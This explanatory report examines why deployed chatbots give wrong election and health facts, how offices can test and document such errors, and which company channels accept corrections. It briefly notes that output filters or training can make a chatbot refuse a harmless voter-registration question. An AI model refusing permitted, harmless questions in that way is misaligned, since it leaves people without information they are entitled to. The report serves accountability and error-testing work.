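# How outside authorities get factual errors in deployed AI systems corrected

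## Why a deployed AI system states false facts, and who can change them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI summaries above Google's search results, generate their answers on the spot. Some of those answers are wrong on matters where a body outside the company has the correct information. For example, an election office has the voter registration deadline, a medical society has guidance on reading a blood test, and a court has the record of what a person did. An external authority is an outside body like these, with legal responsibility for a fact or recognised expertise on it. It can see that an answer is wrong but usually can't fix it, because the system that produced the answer belongs to someone else.

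A deployed AI system may involve two organizations: the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers it to the public in a product. OpenAI plays both roles for ChatGPT, as Google does for its search summaries. A bank or city government with a chatbot on its website is normally only a deployer and rents its model.

### How many people ask

According to the best current figures, few American adults ask chatbots about voting. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from mid-October 2026, 8% were using chatbots for information on that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Most of them wanted to know candidates' positions. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of the group (±5.7 points) wanted information on registration, polling places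 or voting by mail. Roughly 3% of American adults were therefore asking chatbots the kind of question that election offices exist to answer.

That count leaves out people who never open a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about half of American adults use chatbots, but six in ten read AI search summaries. A voter who types a deadline question into Google may get an AI answer without looking for one. In a May poll of registered voters, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), 62% were likely to use Google Search to learn about candidates, compared with 15% for a chatbot. A British figure that counts chatbots and AI search together is higher. According to the newsletter anchorchange, one in five British adults, or more than 10 million people, use them to look for information about elections.

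Health questions are far more common. More than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT one every day, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). One in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users at the time sent a health prompt each week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. In October 2026, American users sent over 40 million messages a week about somebody else's care alone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. That figure counts messages, so the number of people is smaller.

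Estimates of how many Americans use AI for health questions differ. Healthcare Dive cites an OpenAI survey in which three in five adults had used AI tools for this purpose within three months. Good Morning America reported Pew's February figure of 20% for medical advice from chatbots, but described it as a share of chatbot users, while Pew's report describes it as a share of all adults. Pew's figure is the safer lower bound because "medical advice" is narrower than "health questions" and OpenAI has an interest in a large number.

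### What produces the answer

Maria, an invented voter, lives in Harrison County, in a state whose legislature last year moved the registration deadline from 30 days before an election to 15. The election is on 3 November, so the deadline is 19 October; under the old rule it would have been 4 October. Her form has to reach the county clerk by the deadline, and a postmark doesn't count. On 14 October, with five days left, she asks a chatbot for the deadline to register to vote in Harrison County.

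The product runs on a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that the developer sets by training on text from before a certain date, the training cutoff. If the cutoff came before the legislature acted, the training text about Maria's state gives only the 30-day deadline, and she reads that she missed it ten days ago. The weights contain no list of deadlines, so nobody can find the date in them and edit it. Training adjusts the weights so that the model produces likely text. The model tends to get a date right when it appears in thousands of documents, but may produce a typical date of that kind when the correct one appears in only a handful.

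This second weakness can cause errors that people tend to blame on the cutoff. PBS reported that when researchers and election officials tested five chatbots in 2024, four stated that Nevada closes voter registration weeks before Election Day. Nevada has had same-day registration since 2019. A five-year-old rule is unlikely to be missing from the training text, so the more likely cause is that most writing about American registration deadlines describes states that close the rolls early.

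The system prompt contains the deployer's standing instructions, which the software adds to each conversation before the user's first word. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes using it to include instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude's website. Deployers also commonly use it to give the model today's date and sometimes the user's rough location. Suppose Maria's location is missing, or wrong because her phone's connection runs through a neighbouring state. ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) quotes West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, on this problem. He says that seven other states have a Harrison County, and that a voter who leaves out the state may get another state's rules. A careful system would ask which state she means, but a system prompt that requires short answers and no follow-up questions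 makes that less likely.

A full address doesn't settle the matter either. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, summarises a Washington Post test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, they named the wrong one 22% of the time. (The article's "nearly 48-percent error rate" therefore counts blanks as errors. On these numbers about 11% of addresses landed in a wrong district.)

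Retrieval, the usual remedy for the cutoff, means looking up documents or data when a question arrives and giving them to the model to answer from. It brings its own errors. The system may not search at all. In Anthropic's test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time and answered the rest from their weights. Or the search may turn up an old page, such as a local newspaper's guide to the previous election that still gives the 30-day rule. Wilkins writes that false information in the Post's guides usually came from AI-generated websites.

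Even when a model finds a good page, it may write something the page doesn't support. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American democracy group States United, cites research for The New York Times that found unsupported answers in 37% to 56% of Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model. The links under an answer therefore don't prove that it is correct, though the research used general questions and an unsupported answer can still be true.

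Many products also run output filters, separate programs that check the model's text and can block or replace it before the user sees it. Filters seldom introduce a wrong date, but they can block a correct one, for example if a filter against election misinformation flags Maria's harmless question and returns a refusal. It is hard to tell from outside whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reproduces a chat in which a West Virginia voter reminds ChatGPT that it once responded to his politics with "I can't help you with that." That sentence could have come from a filter, the weights or the system prompt.

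The last part of the system is the page around the answer, including links, warnings and banners that the model doesn't write. When someone asks about registration, Claude's website shows a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. The banner stays correct even when the answer is wrong, but Maria then has to notice it and decide which to trust. Deployers can also change the page without notice. In early February 2026, midway through States United's testing, Google began to replace its written summaries on election questions with bare lists of links. The summaries had mentioned a state's official election site 55.6% of the time, but the lists never did. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, its reply mentioned accuracy and making search more monetizable. This is weak evidence, because a model has no special access to its company's motives.

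Maria can lose her vote even if every layer works as intended. The answer "The deadline is 19 October" is true, but it omits that the form must arrive by that date, not just be postmarked by then. If she posts it on the 17th and it arrives on the 20th, it will be too late.

### Who controls each layer

For ChatGPT or Google's summaries, one company controls the whole stack. Where a business builds on another company's model, control splits roughly like this:

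| Layer | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer. The deployer can switch to another model, and some developers sell extra training on top of theirs. |
| System prompt | The deployer. |
| Retrieval | The deployer if it runs its own search, the developer if the deployer uses the developer's search tool. |
| Output filters | Either, and often both run one. |
| Page around the answer | The deployer. |

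If a county clerk complains to the deployer, it can reply that the developer is responsible for the model, and the developer can reply that the error comes from the deployer's prompt or search. The clerk has no good way to tell which is right. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose their sources.

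The clerk controls nothing listed in the table. The closest thing the election office controls is its own website, which the AI system may or may not retrieve. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, which compiles it with state and local election officials. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, described a similar arrangement for Google's AI search products and the Gemini app. A clerk's change can now reach the answer through that intermediary, for as long as the companies keep the connection.

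### Who objects, and to what

An election office is the source most likely to be right about Maria's deadline. States United explains that the office administers the deadline it publishes, so a change appears there first. OpenAI agrees, and calls election officials "the authority on voting rules". But the office has no general power to make OpenAI act.

A regulator, such as a data protection authority or a consumer protection agency, can have that power where the law gives it grounds. But it may know nothing about registration deadlines and have to rely on someone else for the facts.

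A medical society has knowledge without either advantage, because it doesn't set the fact and can't order anyone to repeat it. Blood tests show how awkward this gets. Laboratories set their own normal ranges, which differ with their equipment and the people they test, so a society may have good reason to call a chatbot's range misleading while some laboratory prints that same range on its reports. (Any of these bodies may also be mistaken or partisan, which is a separate difficulty.)

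The proof an objector needs depends on what is wrong with the answer. Some answers are false. In an example Wilkins takes from the Post, ChatGPT gave a Missouri voter a Senate race that wasn't on this year's ballot, and the official list of contests is enough to prove the error. Other answers are outdated. Maria's 4 October date was correct until last year, and the date of the new law gives the deployer reason to suspect the training cutoff or an old page.

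Misleadingly incomplete answers are the hardest to complain about because they contain no false sentence. In autumn 2025, States United found verifiable errors in 6.9% of Google's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In early 2026 it found none in either, though the second round used fewer states and more kinds of question, so the two aren't strictly comparable. In that second round, ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about governors' races and mentioned a state election site in only 39.4% of its responses overall. A deployer that counted only false statements would have missed these omissions. They don't look inevitable, because ChatGPT mentioned the state site 88.2% of the time when asked for the nearest polling place, a question it couldn't answer without an address.

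Both results are probably sound, even though States United found no errors and the Post found some eight months later. States United asked general questions about three states, whereas the Post asked for complete guides to particular voters' ballots, which gives a chatbot many more chances to make mistakes.

### No fixed text to correct

A chatbot has no stored sentence to correct, because it writes a new answer each time. When a newspaper or web page gives the wrong deadline, a clerk can ask the editor to fix it, and every later reader sees the correction. A chatbot's answer can vary with the phrasing of the question, the search results at that moment, and the randomness developers build into its choice of words. It may also vary with the user. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes a research project on such differences, whose leaders think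 it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. The format can change too. States United noticed that Google's written summaries returned for a few days in mid-February before links replaced them again.

The clerk's screenshot shows only what one person saw once. An employee who repeats the question may get the right date and close the complaint in good faith. The clerk may also never get a screenshot, because Maria's answer appears only on her phone, whereas the whole county can see a misprint in the local paper. If Maria concludes that she has missed the deadline, she has no reason to call the election office.

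Correcting the source doesn't remove every copy of the error either. Even if the clerk persuades the newspaper to fix its old voting guide, the 30-day rule will still be in the weights and on any other pages that copied it. To change what Maria reads, the deployer or the developer has to change one of the layers, which may also change any other answer that depends on that layer, including the answers for the other Harrison Counties.

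## Testing a system's answers and documenting an error

If the clerk wants a deployer to fix Maria's answer, a screenshot is a start, but a record of how often the system gives the wrong deadline is much harder to dismiss. To make one, the clerk picks questions that voters ask, gets the correct answers from the responsible office, asks the system each question many times, codes its answers by fixed rules and saves the details of every run. Research groups have run larger tests of this kind and reported error rates for election questions from 0% to about half. Most of that spread comes from the choices they made at these steps.

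### Questions and correct answers

States United used short templates, such as "When is the primary election in Arizona?" *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test by Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), the nonprofit Gardner founded, which instead took its questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete searches. Those questions are close to what people type into a search box, but people probably write longer messages to chatbots.

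Election offices know which questions cause trouble. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask, then put seven common questions and eight state-specific ones to six models for each of ten states. A county clerk could compile a similar list of questions from the office's phone log.

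The test should include broad questions as well as specific ones. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of the 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a matching signature could suffice. So a chatbot that correctly answers "What is the registration deadline in Harrison County?" may still fail on "I just moved here, how do I vote?"

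Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes a way to test a system with more questions than experts can write themselves. Outside specialists write a first set and record the correct answers, and a language model then generates hundreds of similar questions. Someone has to check the generated questions because not all of them are relevant. In a random sample of 64 from a set of more than 700 about European elections, 89% were relevant extensions of the originals.

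Testers should write down the correct answers before assessing the chatbot's. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote a reference answer to each factual question, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes, and verified it against official sources. A tester who relies on an outdated copy of the law can miss a chatbot's error. Arizona, for example, used to give voters five business days after a federal election to fix a mismatched signature, but a temporary law makes it five calendar days in 2026. Five of the six models gave the old deadline, and a tester working from the old statute would have marked them correct.

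The reference answer to Maria's question is "19 October; the clerk must have the form by then, and a postmark doesn't count." The clerk should note when the office last confirmed this answer, because a court or legislature can change the rule between the test and the complaint.

### Asking the question and saving the result

Each run should start in a new conversation with memory switched off. Otherwise the chatbot may repeat a correction the clerk gave it earlier. States United tested ChatGPT while logged out and Google mainly in a private browser window. De la Fuente and colleagues reset the memory of Meta's chatbot after every question, but couldn't be sure that this cleared everything.

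The clerk also has to test the product Maria used. Large studies often use an API, which lets other companies' software send questions to a model, because a script can then collect thousands of answers. But an API may lack the public app's system prompt, filters and election banners.

Companies have rejected test results because the system tested was not the product the public would use. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024), in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, report on the January 2024 AI Democracy Projects workshop, which found the errors about same-day registration in Nevada. The workshop tested Meta's Llama 2 model through an API. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use a different product, Meta AI. His objection was reasonable with respect to Meta AI, but the public could also use Llama 2 through other chatbots, such as Poe.

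De la Fuente and colleagues used APIs for five of their six models and acknowledge the same weakness. Testing the public apps at scale is hard. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, on the 2024 German state elections, that barriers to data access limited its work on chatbots other than Microsoft's Copilot. A clerk with one complaint needs only dozens of answers and can collect them by hand in the app.

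For every run, the clerk should save:

- the exact prompt and its language
- the date and time, with the time zone
- the product, and whether it was the app, the website or an API
- the model's name and version, if the product shows them
- the device's location, and whether the user was signed in
- the full answer as text, with its links, and a screenshot

The version shows later readers which software was tested. Angwin and colleagues recorded the exact version, "GPT-4-0613", so readers can tell that the findings don't describe today's ChatGPT. The tester's location matters because there are seven other Harrison Counties, and the system may answer about the wrong one. A tester elsewhere can use a VPN, which makes a device appear to be in another place, as de la Fuente and colleagues did to test Meta's chatbot.

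The links in an answer can help show which layer of the system caused an error. In the ISD test, only a third of the answers without a citation were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched the web. A screenshot also records what appeared around the answer, such as a banner that sent the voter to a reliable source.

### Coding the answers

Two people should be able to code the same answer and agree. De la Fuente and colleagues sort answers to factual questions into four categories, plus refusals. Applied to Maria's deadline, their scheme looks like this:

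| Chatbot's answer | Code |
|---|---|
| 19 October, and the clerk must have the form by then | Accurate, specific and clear |
| 19 October | Incomplete: the core is right, but a voter who follows it could fail |
| 4 October | Outdated |
| 26 October | Inaccurate |
| A refusal | Declined to respond |

States United would probably count an answer of just "19 October" as accurate, because it judges accuracy only on the claims an answer makes and codes completeness separately. The same answer can therefore raise one group's headline figure for bad answers without changing another's.

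Judges also disagree when they share a definition. At the 2024 workshop, more than 40 election officials, AI experts, journalists and others spent a day judging 130 answers, after five models had each answered 26 questions. They voted in teams of two to six. Team majorities rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, and 63% got that rating from at least one judge. On one team only the election officials voted, apparently because the others didn't feel they knew the subject well enough. The judges could see which model had written each answer, so a company's reputation may have swayed some votes.

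The ISD team had a language model flag possible mistakes in the answers to factual questions. Seven analysts then coded those answers by hand, and analysts independently reviewed a sample of 300. A county office can't match that, but it can hide the product names from the employees who code the answers and have a second employee code some of them without seeing the first employee's codes.

### Why the published results differ

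Two further tests went beyond elections. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of them with the BBC. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from four assistants. They used 30 core news questions, according to Radiodays Europe. The German broadcaster DW gives "Can Trump run for a third term?" as an example. An earlier BBC round, in February 2025, had found significant issues in more than half of the answers. There doesn't seem to have been a third round.

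The other test comes from Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbot answers. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news.

| Test | Answers from | Size and scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | 130 answers, 5 models | 51% inaccurate |
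| EBU and BBC | Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 answers on news, 4 assistants, 14 languages | 45% with a significant issue, 20% with major accuracy issues |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 497 answers, 3 questions, 6 states | Factual errors in 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 402 answers, 8 question types, 3 states | No factual errors, many incomplete answers |
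| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Law | Published May 2026 | Over 3,100 questions, 4 chatbots | Nearly 36% of election answers with a factual error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues (ISD) | June 2026 | 2,400 answers, 6 models, 10 states, English and Spanish | 12% of English and 18% of Spanish answers to factual questions outdated or inaccurate |
| Gardner (IFPG) | October 2026 | Voting-logistics sample, 7 products | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate, 5.9% able to mislead a voter |

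Much of the spread in the last column comes from differences in definition. Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection". One of Forum AI's experts wrote in their newsletter, anchorchange, that the tools get it wrong "nearly every time". That claim seems to be based on the 90% figure, which includes answers with correct facts but poorly chosen sources.

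De la Fuente and colleagues' headline figure for English is 29%, but more than half of the answers it counts were only incomplete. Without them the rate is 12%, close to IFPG's 13.9%, even though the two groups used different questions and mostly different products. The best estimate is probably that chatbots answered about one in eight questions about voting rules incorrectly in 2026. That may be somewhat high for the country as a whole, because ISD picked states partly for their recent rule changes and IFPG studied battleground races.

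The two groups differ on how harmful these errors are. ISD considers all of its 12% potentially misleading, whereas IFPG applies that label to only 5.9% of answers, those with errors that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Longer answers are also more likely to fail when one error makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a one-claim answer would fail 2% of the time and a 20-claim answer 33% of the time. At the 2024 workshop, inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones. Length may explain part of Forum AI's 36% figure, since questions about politics tend to get longer answers than questions about a date.

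Error rates also vary widely between products, which an average does not show. IFPG found that one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could miss the chance to register.

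OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings and Microsoft replied with a general statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR story. IFPG's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, so it's hard to say whether the gap between Claude and Copilot is due to chance. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT is easier to believe because ISD also found one. In ISD's English test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so 64% of the time.

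Rankings can change within a year. Gemini was the worst of the four assistants in the EBU test, with issues in 76% of its answers according to Gizmodo, but it was second best of six in ISD's test, where 84% of its answers were accurate and complete. Google had released newer models between the two tests. The EBU also counted missing or misleading sources as issues, which ISD's accuracy codes don't. A company's chatbot and its search summaries can also differ. In the experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots exposed users to fewer falsehoods presented uncritically than ordinary search results did, while AI summaries exposed them to more.

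The date of a test also matters. ISD collected its answers in June, four months before OpenAI announced that ChatGPT draws on Democracy Works' voting data, so ISD's figures can't show whether the data helped. Answers can also drift during a campaign. According to Fortune (2025), an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 election found that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models linked Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". Answers about voting rules may drift less than impressions of candidates, but a test from the spring is still weak evidence about a system's answers in the autumn.

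Answer quality also varies by language. In ISD's test, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out. IFPG found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, a difference that a count of false statements would miss.

### How many times to ask

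Suppose a chatbot gets Maria's question wrong in a share *p* of runs, and no run affects another. One run comes out right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all come out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of catching the error, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). If the error rate *p* is IFPG's 5.9%, *n* is −2.996 / −0.0608, or 49.3, so the clerk needs 50 runs.

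| Error rate | Chance of seeing it in 1 run | In 10 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 33% | 98% | 8 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5.9% | 5.9% | 46% | 50 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 299 |

If an error appears in 5.9% of a system's answers, a deployer's employee who repeats the question once will miss it 94 times out of 100. An employee who repeats it ten times will still miss the error more often than not.

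Fifty runs are enough to prove that the error exists, but they give only a rough estimate of its rate. If 3 of the 50 answers are wrong, the observed rate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The clerk can write "3 of 50 runs gave the wrong deadline" but should be wary of writing "the chatbot is wrong 6% of the time".

IFPG's figure of 5.9% is an average over many questions and several products, so it may not be the error rate for any single question. The average would be the same if every question failed in one run out of 17, or if one question in 17 failed every time. In the second case, fifty repeats of a question the chatbot always gets right would reveal no errors, while fifty different questions would probably include at least one that fails.

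Real errors seem to lie between these extremes. In ISD's test, 7 to 9 of the 12 answers to each of four questions were outdated or inaccurate, far above the average, but the same model could be right about a rule in one answer and wrong in the next. A small office could sensibly ask a few dozen questions once or twice each, then repeat any that get suspicious answers up to 50 times.

### What no errors in 402 answers shows

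A clean result is harder to interpret than an error. If the clerk asks *n* times and sees no mistake, the true rate may still be above zero. The usual approach is to find the highest rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit on the error rate is about 6% after 50 runs without an error (5.8% without the approximation) and about 1% after 300. The clerk can use the same rule when retesting after a patch.

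For States United's second round, the upper limit is 3/402, or about 0.75%. Taken at face value, the study rules out an error rate much above 1 in 130 for the questions tested. An error rate at that limit would still produce about 7,500 wrong answers in every million.

The real limit is higher, because many of the 402 answers had no prose that could be wrong. All 79 answers from the account with a history of election-skeptic browsing were only lists of links, which States United records as nine words each. Excluding them leaves at most 323 answers with prose and raises the limit to 0.93%. Many of the answers from Google's private-window test were also lists of links. The pooled figure also covers two products, so the limit for either one alone is higher.

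The answers weren't independent either. Once the states and offices are filled in, States United's list comes to roughly 30 distinct questions, each asked many times. In the worst case, a chatbot would always get a given question right or always get it wrong, so the repeats would add no information and the limit for one product would be 3/30, or 10%. Even then, a ChatGPT that still made errors at the autumn rate of 8.2% would have answered all 30 questions correctly only about 8% of the time, so the improvement between the rounds is probably real.

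Repeating a test won't show the clerk how a system answers questions that weren't in it. ISD tested ten states, including all three from States United's second round, and asked about finer points of the law there. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time. In Pennsylvania, every model wrongly stated, in at least one language, that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had left the date off the outer envelope or written the wrong one. A 2025 court ruling had ended that rule. States United's questions covered how to vote by mail in Pennsylvania, but not what happens to a ballot with a mistake on it.

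## Where to send a report, and what it should contain

Suppose an AI app tells Maria that voter registration closes earlier than it does, and she phones the election office to ask why. The clerk asks the app the same question 50 times and gets the wrong date in 3 answers. AI companies publish many addresses for complaints, but most are for illegal content, security holes or personal data. The routes that clearly accept a plain factual error are the thumbs-down button at OpenAI and Anthropic and an email address at Anthropic, though neither company promises a reply.

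The main routes would treat a wrong registration deadline roughly like this:

| Route | Does the error qualify? | Reply | Time target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: thumbs-down | Yes | Not promised | None |
| OpenAI: content report form | Only if it breaks a policy or law | Receipt | None |
| OpenAI: privacy request | No, only errors about a person | Yes, judging by OpenAI's figures | None in the policy |
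| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Case by case | Not promised | None |
| OpenAI: security report | No | Acknowledgement | 3 business days |
| OpenAI: government portal | Only as a request to remove content | Yes, in English | None |
| Claude: thumbs-down or email | Yes | Not promised | None |
| Anthropic: contact for authorities | Not mentioned | Not promised | None |
| Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok: feedback buttons | Probably | Not promised | None |

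### OpenAI

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to flag "unsafe or incorrect replies" with the thumbs-down button or its reporting process. The button is under the answer, so the complaint is linked to the exact conversation, but only someone who has that conversation open can press it. Maria can press it on her phone, and the clerk can press it under the three wrong answers from the office's test. OpenAI's help page on wrong answers, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, advises users to check important facts but doesn't mention the button.

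OpenAI's *Report Content* form is for "potential policy violations or illegal content". A mistake about a deadline is probably neither, since OpenAI's usage policies mainly restrict what users do with its products. OpenAI also asks for URLs on the form, but an answer in a private chat has none unless the user creates a shared link to the conversation. If OpenAI acts on a policy violation, it notifies the owner of the content but doesn't promise to tell the person who complained.

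The form may still help if a bad web page caused the error. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported domains and apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. If the wrong answers all link to a newspaper's old voting guide, the clerk can report that guide. Naming the exact page is wise, because a filter on the whole domain would also hide the newspaper's correct articles.

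A person whom ChatGPT describes falsely can also ask OpenAI to correct or remove the information, according to the company's *US privacy policy* (2026) and *Europe privacy policy* (2026). OpenAI will consider the request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models", and could therefore answer that a correction isn't possible. The policies don't cover content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so someone whom a bank's chatbot describes falsely would probably have to start with the bank.

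OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests through this route worldwide in 2024, completed 98.6% of them at least in part, and took less than 72 hours on average, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). But these figures don't separate corrections to account details from corrections to what ChatGPT tells other people. Most of the requests were probably about accounts, since a misspelt name in an account is far easier to change than a model's output. OpenAI's only example of a reason for denial, that it couldn't verify the account, also suggests this.

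Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, are a poor fit for factual errors. When OpenAI opened its first in 2023, it excluded the content of ChatGPT's answers because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted by TechTarget. That reason is fair, since the system has no stored sentence to correct.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), is broader. It covers agents (AI systems that take actions for a user) that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI may also accept other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A clerk could argue that a wrong deadline keeps people from voting. The clerk would find it harder to name a discrete step, because outsiders can't see whether the model, the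 system prompt or the search caused the error. Frequency could also be a problem, since OpenAI requires faults in hijacked agents to appear at least half the time, and a deadline that is wrong in 3 of 50 runs would fall far short of that.

OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but it excludes model hallucinations from that policy and asks people to report them elsewhere. None of the other routes has a time target.

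### Anthropic

Anthropic more explicitly accepts reports of factual errors. Its *Usage Policy* asks people to report outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased, or harmful", either with the thumbs-down button or by email to its user safety team. The clerk can email the full record of 50 runs without having access to Maria's conversation. *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* also offers the button and an email address.

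Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about web pages. According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, anyone asking the company to block a URL that already appears in Claude's answers must prove they own it, for example with a domain registration receipt. So only the newspaper, not the clerk, could ask Anthropic to block the newspaper's old voting guide. The clerk can deal with old pages on the county's own website, and Anthropic recommends deleting a page as the surest way to keep it out of Claude's answers.

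Anthropic also runs private bug bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. The bounties cover vulnerabilities in its models and security, so the user safety address is the better choice for reporting a wrong date.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Grok also have feedback buttons. The formal reporting routes are narrower or harder to find, and none of the four companies seems to promise a reply or a deadline when someone reports a wrong answer.

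Google pays for reports of some attacks on its AI products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reporting systems, found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in this programme. Google sends reports about content elsewhere and has a separate form for illegal content. A factual error such as a wrong deadline is not an attack, and in most places it is not illegal, so it usually fits neither the programme nor that form.

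Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA) Contact Information* directs the public to customer support or, for harmful content and policy violations, to a form called Report a Concern. Meta and xAI don't seem to publish any route for factual errors beyond the buttons. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found nothing about safeguards for Meta AI in Meta's election statement and no clear election policy at xAI.

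Perplexity, an AI search company, lists "misinformation" and "outdated information" among the problems it wants reported, according to Gomez in *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*. It asks for a link to the query, a description of the error and the expected result, where the person reporting the error can state the correct answer.

If the chatbot belongs to a bank or a city government, the first report should go to that organization, with a copy to the developer.

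### Routes for election offices and health bodies

No company seems to publish a route for election offices or health bodies to correct its answers. The material companies publish for public authorities is mostly about removing content.

OpenAI's help page on a European law about online services, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, directs authorities to Kodex, an online portal for government requests. Officials need an account with a government credential and should write in English. OpenAI reserves the portal for EU authorities and for other governments' requests to remove content.

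The closest thing to an election route is OpenAI's set of published instructions for reports about Brazil's 2026 elections. Under these instructions, authorities use the Kodex portal and everyone else uses the content report form. One of the portal's two main paths is for content that an authority wants OpenAI to remove or restrict.

The clerk wants the answer corrected, not removed. Maria needs to see 19 October, and if OpenAI responded to a removal request by stopping ChatGPT from answering questions about registration in Harrison County, she would see no date. A clerk who uses a channel for removal requests should state the correct answer and ask for a correction in the first line.

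A medical society has even fewer options, because it usually isn't a government authority and so can't use the portal. If it objects to a chatbot's account of a blood test, it has the same button and form as any other user, whatever its expertise.

Anthropic's *Point of Contact for Authorities and Regulators* gives an email address for officials who need a contact, want information or documents, or want content removed. It doesn't mention factual corrections, but a county clerk, as a government official, could at least ask who handles them. Microsoft's equivalent is for EU authorities and requires the official's name, the authority's name and an email address associated with the authority. These checks let the company know that a report comes from the office responsible for the fact.

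European routes for reporting errors may change soon. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

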